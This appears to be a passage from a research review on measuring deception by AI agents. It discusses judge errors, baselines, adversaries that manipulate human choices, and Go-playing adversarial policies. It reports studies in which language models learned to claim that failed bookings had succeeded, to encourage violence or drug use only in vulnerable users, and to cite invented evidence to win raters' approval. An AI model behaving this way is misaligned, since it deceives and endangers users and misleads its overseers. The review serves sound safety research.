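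Judges can also label a response deceptive when it is not. Many tests give a model a fictional role, such as a secret agent guarding documents, and mark it as dishonest if it lies in character. Smith and colleagues found that Gemini answered one of these prompts with stage directions about its posture and voice, so it was probably writing fiction. In another test, Google's Gemma gave a wrong answer to a user who claimed to be making a weapon, then immediately said it was trying to disrupt the plan. A judge that only checked whether the answer was true would miss this disclosure and count the response as deception.

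Researchers can reduce these errors by asking the judge narrower questions. In Four Bridges, three judge models label what each message says, without knowing the speaker's role, the death room or the result. A fixed rule combines the labels with the facts of the game to classify each run, and the majority decides. The three judges agreed on 346 of 392 runs. Three people who classified 24 of the runs agreed with the program's exact category 85% of the time on average, and with its broader division into honest, deceptive and mixed runs 91% of the time. These figures are much higher than the 40.9% consistency of Gemini's message labels in Milkowski and Weninger's study, though 24 runs is a small sample.

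Casey and colleagues also ran their rule twice, once on everything the informed agent wrote and once on what the other agents received. The results differed in 13 runs because some messages arrived late or incomplete. The messages as written are better evidence of how the informed agent meant to behave, but the messages as received better explain the other agents' losses.

| Measure | What the researcher must know | What it can wrongly count | What it can miss |
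|---|---|---|---|
| Target's beliefs | The true state, and the target's beliefs before and after | Honest messages the target misunderstands | False beliefs the agent leaves in place |
| Target's payoff | What the target would have earned otherwise | Bad luck and ordinary competition | Lies that nobody believes |
| False statements and broken promises | The true state or the promise, and what the agent knew | Errors and random choices | Misleading truths and silence |
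| Judge's rating | The transcript, and usually the true state | Fiction and instructions to play a role | Vague answers that imply a falsehood |

### How chance and weak play look like deception

Researchers often compare an agent with one that never misleads anyone. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that perfect behaviour is the wrong comparison, because any agent with some randomness will fall short of it. The paper describes a chess study that counted a language model's unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opposing program, a measure that would also count ordinary bad moves. The study also found that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which is much harder to explain as weak play.

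A random agent is a more informative comparison. Three of Shi's games offer two actions and three offer six, so an agent that ignored its announcement and chose at random would break its word half the time in the smaller games and five times in six in the larger ones. With all the games weighted equally, its average would be 67%, higher than the language models' 56.6%. The models took more than 70% of the profitable deviations in the two-action games, where a random agent would take half, and this is better evidence that they pursued their own interests.

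Belief measures have the same weakness. Suppose a target considers two roles equally likely and expects one role to choose an action 60% of the time and the other to choose it 20% of the time. If the players behave as expected, the target's probability for the true role has a geometric average of 0.55. If they instead choose at random between the two available actions, regardless of role, the average falls to 0.45. This is lower than the 0.5 the target would have scored by ignoring the actions, even though nobody tried to mislead it. A target that knew the players were random would have kept its probability at 0.5.

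### Controls for a trained deceiver

The Rescue the General study, *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, contains most of the controls a researcher needs. The groups with and without the deception bonus had the same networks, including the one that predicts what others will think, so that network cannot explain the difference between the two groups.

If the target predicts worse than a player who has seen nothing would, this suggests that it has drawn wrong conclusions from what it saw, rather than learned too little. This can happen without deception, as the example of random players shows.

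Agents that train together can develop habits that work only on each other. Aitchison and colleagues therefore tested each run every ten million interactions in 128 games, 16 against opponents from each of the eight runs. This protects the comparison of scores, but the role predictions came from the training games. Blue players who faced red players rewarded for deception may have predicted roles badly because they had learned less, not because the red players fooled them. One could check this by having blue players from the group without the bonus play both kinds of red player.

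It also helps to log the deception bonus for players who never receive it, because a researcher who measured only the rewarded players would have missed the green players' disguise.

A false message may have no effect on the receiver. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) distinguishes "positive signaling", in which a message depends on what the sender has seen or plans to do, from "positive listening", in which the message changes what the receiver does. One can test for listening by replacing the message with a blank and checking whether the receiver acts differently. The same comparison can separate errors caused by the deceiver from errors the receiver would have made anyway.

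The measure also needs to be tested on agents whose honesty the researcher can control. Casey and colleagues added an "honesty" direction to the internal activity of an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, at four strengths. The share of runs they classified as deceptive fell from 86% without the change to 67%, 35%, 4% and 0% as the strength increased. A measure that responded mainly to noise would not have fallen so steadily. The 0% result also suggests that the measure rarely mistakes an honest agent for a deceptive one in this game.

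Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when deception is rare. Suppose a measure flags 60% of deceptive runs and 5% of honest ones. If 100 of 1,000 runs are deceptive, it will flag 60 deceptive runs and 45 honest ones, so more than four in ten of its alarms will be false. Alon's detector had a high false-alarm rate, since it ended many games with senders that were truly random.

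## Testing on people and unfamiliar opponents

A deceptive agent usually learns against a simulated target, and researchers often measure its success on the same target. Such tests don't show whether it could mislead anyone else, or whether people would call its behaviour deceptive.

### How well regret matches people's ratings

Abdulhai and colleagues tested their 2024 definition of deception, which scores a speaker by what the listener loses by listening, against the judgement of 50 people. Each person rated the deceptiveness of ten interactions from each of three scenarios on a scale of 1 to 5, for a total of 1,500 interactions. The scenarios were a house sale, a nutritionist advising a patient, and small talk between two colleagues. The table gives the correlation between these ratings and each score.

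| Scenario | Regret in earnings | Regret in belief accuracy | Both combined | GPT-4's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

In every scenario, people's ratings correlated more strongly with the listener's beliefs than with the listener's earnings. Measured by squared correlation, the combined score accounts for about half of the variation in ratings in the house sale, but only 14% for nutrition advice and 23% for small talk.

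The comparison with GPT-4 is biased towards the combined score, because Abdulhai and colleagues used regression to choose the weights that best fit the ratings. A combination fitted this way always matches those ratings at least as well as either part alone. In the house sale, the combined score improved on belief accuracy alone by only 0.03. A stricter test would apply the same weights to new people and new scenarios.

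The raters also judged other people's conversations. Someone who reads a seller's pitch at leisure may notice a trick that would have worked on them as a buyer, so the raters' scores cannot show whom a deceiver would mislead.

### From a simulated person to real ones

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested learned manipulation directly on people. Their method has three steps.

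1. People play a game under ordinary conditions. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the past, learns to predict each person's next choice.
2. The researchers freeze this network and use reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, against it. The adversary controls part of what the network experiences, such as which choices earn a reward, and it gains when the network behaves as the adversary's designers want.
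3. New people play against the adversary. The network tracks their choices, and the adversary can use its summary to decide what to do next.

In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, hoping for a small reward. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square but tried to make people prefer one of them. The researchers fitted the network to data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. These people chose the favoured square 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the network. The adversary therefore moved people's choices away from an even split about three quarters as far as it moved the network's.

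The adversary put rewards on the favoured square when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one. Suppose that in 100 rounds someone chooses the favoured square 70 times and finds 20 rewards, and chooses the other 30 times and finds 3. The favoured square seems to give a reward 29% of the time and the other 10%, although each had a reward in 25 of the 100 rounds. Every reward is genuine, but the person is misled by assuming that the rewards do not depend on their own earlier choices.

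In the second game, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the 350 symbols and did not see how people responded. It placed more of the rare symbols late in the task, when people made more mistakes. The 139 people who faced this order averaged 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 for a random order. This 23% increase probably comes from lapses in attention, so it is hard to call the effect deception.

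The third game was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could invest any part of them with a trustee. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the trustee returned a share of it. One adversary played the trustee and tried to earn as much as it could. It repaid generously at first, returning up to 75% when someone invested very little, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Another adversary tried to equalize the players' total earnings. If a person invested 10 units, it returned about a third of the resulting 30, which left each player with about 20.

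The selfish adversary earned significantly more from people than a trustee that repaid at random did, and the fair adversary left a smaller gap between the players' earnings. Both did slightly worse with people than with the network. Random repayment is a weak comparison for the selfish adversary because it gives back half the money on average. Comparing the adversary with the best announced policy, as in Ahmadi's deception bonus, would show how much it gained from the betrayal itself.

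Dezfouli and colleagues also tested adversaries against targets they weren't trained for. An adversary trained against Q-learning in the two-square game got the Q-learner to choose the favoured square 73.4% of the time, but got the network fitted to people to choose it only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained for people reached 55.2% against a simulated Q-learner. Both tests were simulated, but they suggest that success against a standard learning algorithm is a poor predictor of success against people.

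The network can also mispredict what people do in the situations the adversary creates, because those situations seldom arise in ordinary play. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to limit this problem. They suggest adding data from people who have faced the adversary, then retraining both programs and repeating the test.

### Later tests on people

A later competition used the same kind of two-option game to compare many algorithms on 3,521 people. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) designed the winning algorithm by hand and describe it in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. The algorithm rewards the favoured option in a regular pattern with slowly lengthening gaps, and breaks the pattern whenever the person tries the other option. People chose the favoured option 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as people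 did with Dezfouli's adversary. The two studies used different participants, but the result suggests that a good guess about human psychology can work as well as reinforcement learning against a fitted network.

People who faced this algorithm and divided their choices fairly evenly found an average of 28 rewards, while the others found 24.6. The preference therefore seems to have cost people money, although those who chose more evenly may have differed in other ways.

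Shani-Narkiss and colleagues take their win as support for qualitative ideas about behaviour. The competition's organizers conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that quantitative models were the most successful way to shape choices. The winning algorithm could react to each choice, while some rivals had to fix all their rewards in advance, so its lead over those rivals does not show which approach works better.

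Some agents can beat people without any model of how people think. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and Moallemi (2025) trained an agent called Solly by self-play in a reduced form of Liar's Poker, in which players make claims about the digits hidden in everyone's hands. Solly won more than half its hands against elite human players. According to the review *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), Solly also used one of the game's options to bluff more than people did, but this has almost no relevance outside the game.

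Solly's success against new opponents is less surprising than the success of Dezfouli's adversary. In a two-player zero-sum game such as Kuhn poker, an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum average payoff against any opponent. An agent whose policy is close to equilibrium can therefore do well without knowing its opponent's mistakes, so its winnings do not measure how much its bluffs misled anyone.

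### Language models trained on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn approval from users simulated by other language models. In one task, an assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to react badly when told about it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage violence or drug use when users wanted approval for it. The original model, Llama 3 8B, had gone through safety training and rarely did such things.

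The researchers then made only a small share of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement. If that share is 2% and everyone else prefers good advice, a model that gives everyone good advice pleases 98% of users, but a model that can tell the groups apart can please them all. The trained model learned to give harmful encouragement to the vulnerable users and treat the others properly. It still learned to single out the vulnerable users when the researchers left out a hint in the users' profiles about who was gullible.

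This behaviour would hardly affect an average over all users, because at most 2% of conversations would be manipulative. The model also scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A tester would need to look at vulnerable users separately, which requires knowing what makes them vulnerable.

Adding ordinary safety data during training did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when it made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by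 mentioning bad weather at the destination.

Other tasks with hidden actions also give agents an incentive to deceive. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, training agents for task success raised their deception rate to nearly 100% in all three tasks, because they could succeed through actions the rater did not see. Training that also made agents account for those actions brought the rate close to zero.

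Williams and colleagues did not test their models on real users, which would have been expensive and possibly unethical. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide some of the missing evidence in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to win approval from automatic substitutes for human raters, then had people judge the results. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The substitute rater for programs approved any program that passed the two simplest tests. It was a fairly good substitute, because its verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

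| Task and substitute rater | Rise in human approval | People's error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, rater trained on similar questions | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, rater trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

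People approved more outputs, although the models' accuracy barely improved. After the models trained with the first rater, people's error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The models had learned to cite selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tend to run. Wen and colleagues gave people only three minutes per question and ten per program, and more time might have helped. The developers had not tried to produce misleading models, and the experiment does not show whether the models intended to mislead.

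Testing on a single group of volunteers is also narrow because people elsewhere may react differently. Akbulut and colleagues instructed Gemini 3 Pro to influence people, rather than specially training it to do so, and found that results differed significantly between the United States, Britain and India. Results also differed between conversations about public policy, finance and health.

### Winning without a clear false belief

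An opponent can lose badly even when nobody can say what it was misled about. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robots to beat fixed opponents that had learned by self-play. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games, while one trained as an adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It fell into contorted positions on the ground, and seeing these made the runner fall over.

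When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, 85 percentage points more than when it could see the adversary. If the adversary's posture counts as a message, it is highly deceptive under the regret definition, because the runner would have done better to ignore it. Ward's definition, however, requires a false belief, and it is not obvious what the runner falsely believed. An unfamiliar opponent was not enough to confuse the runner, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

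*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar weakness in KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo but lost to human amateurs. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. For most of the game, often until one move before the capture, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%.

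KataGo's estimate was certainly a false expectation, but the error came from KataGo's training. The adversary steered the game to positions where that error mattered. It did not disguise its type or break a pattern it had taught KataGo to expect, and the whole board is visible in Go. This is closer to exploiting an existing mistake than to deceiving an opponent, even though the adversary benefited enormously.

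Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But a Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The expert also beat Leela Zero, and other people have used the strategy against several more programs. The adversary's low win rates against these programs thus hid a weakness they shared with KataGo. A deceiver that fails against a new opponent may likewise need only a small adjustment to succeed.

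### Defending against the next attacker

Training against a known adversary usually stops that adversary. In Gleave's experiments, this training cut the adversary's win rate against a runner from 87% to about 10%, but a newly trained adversary then won at least as often as the first originally had. The new adversary won by tripping the runner, so the training may have fixed the confusion the first adversary caused without making the runner safe from other attacks. A runner trained only against the adversary also lost its ability to play against ordinary blockers.

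KataGo's developers set a small fraction of its practice games to start from positions typical of the ring attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each.

| Defence | Result against new adversaries |
|---|---|
| Practice from positions typical of the attack | One adversary won 91% of games with a new trick, and another won 56% with a larger ring even when KataGo searched very deeply |
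| Nine rounds of training an attacker and a defender in turn | A new ring attack won 81% of games, using less than 5% of the defender's training computation |
| A different type of neural network | Ring attacks still worked |

The 91% and 81% figures are for a version of KataGo that searched 512 positions per move, more than it needs to be superhuman. Deeper search made both attacks less effective. The defences also made some new attacks harder to find. But the defended programs did not generalize from the rings they had seen to slightly different ones, although people find all of these rings easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because a program that only plays an equally strong copy of itself gains little from exploring such positions.

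The same test would suit defences against deceivers. Alon's detector was tested against deceivers that could simulate it and adapt, and Kramár's sanctions were tested against a deviator tuned to exploit them. Testing a defence only against the deceiver it was designed to stop is much less demanding.
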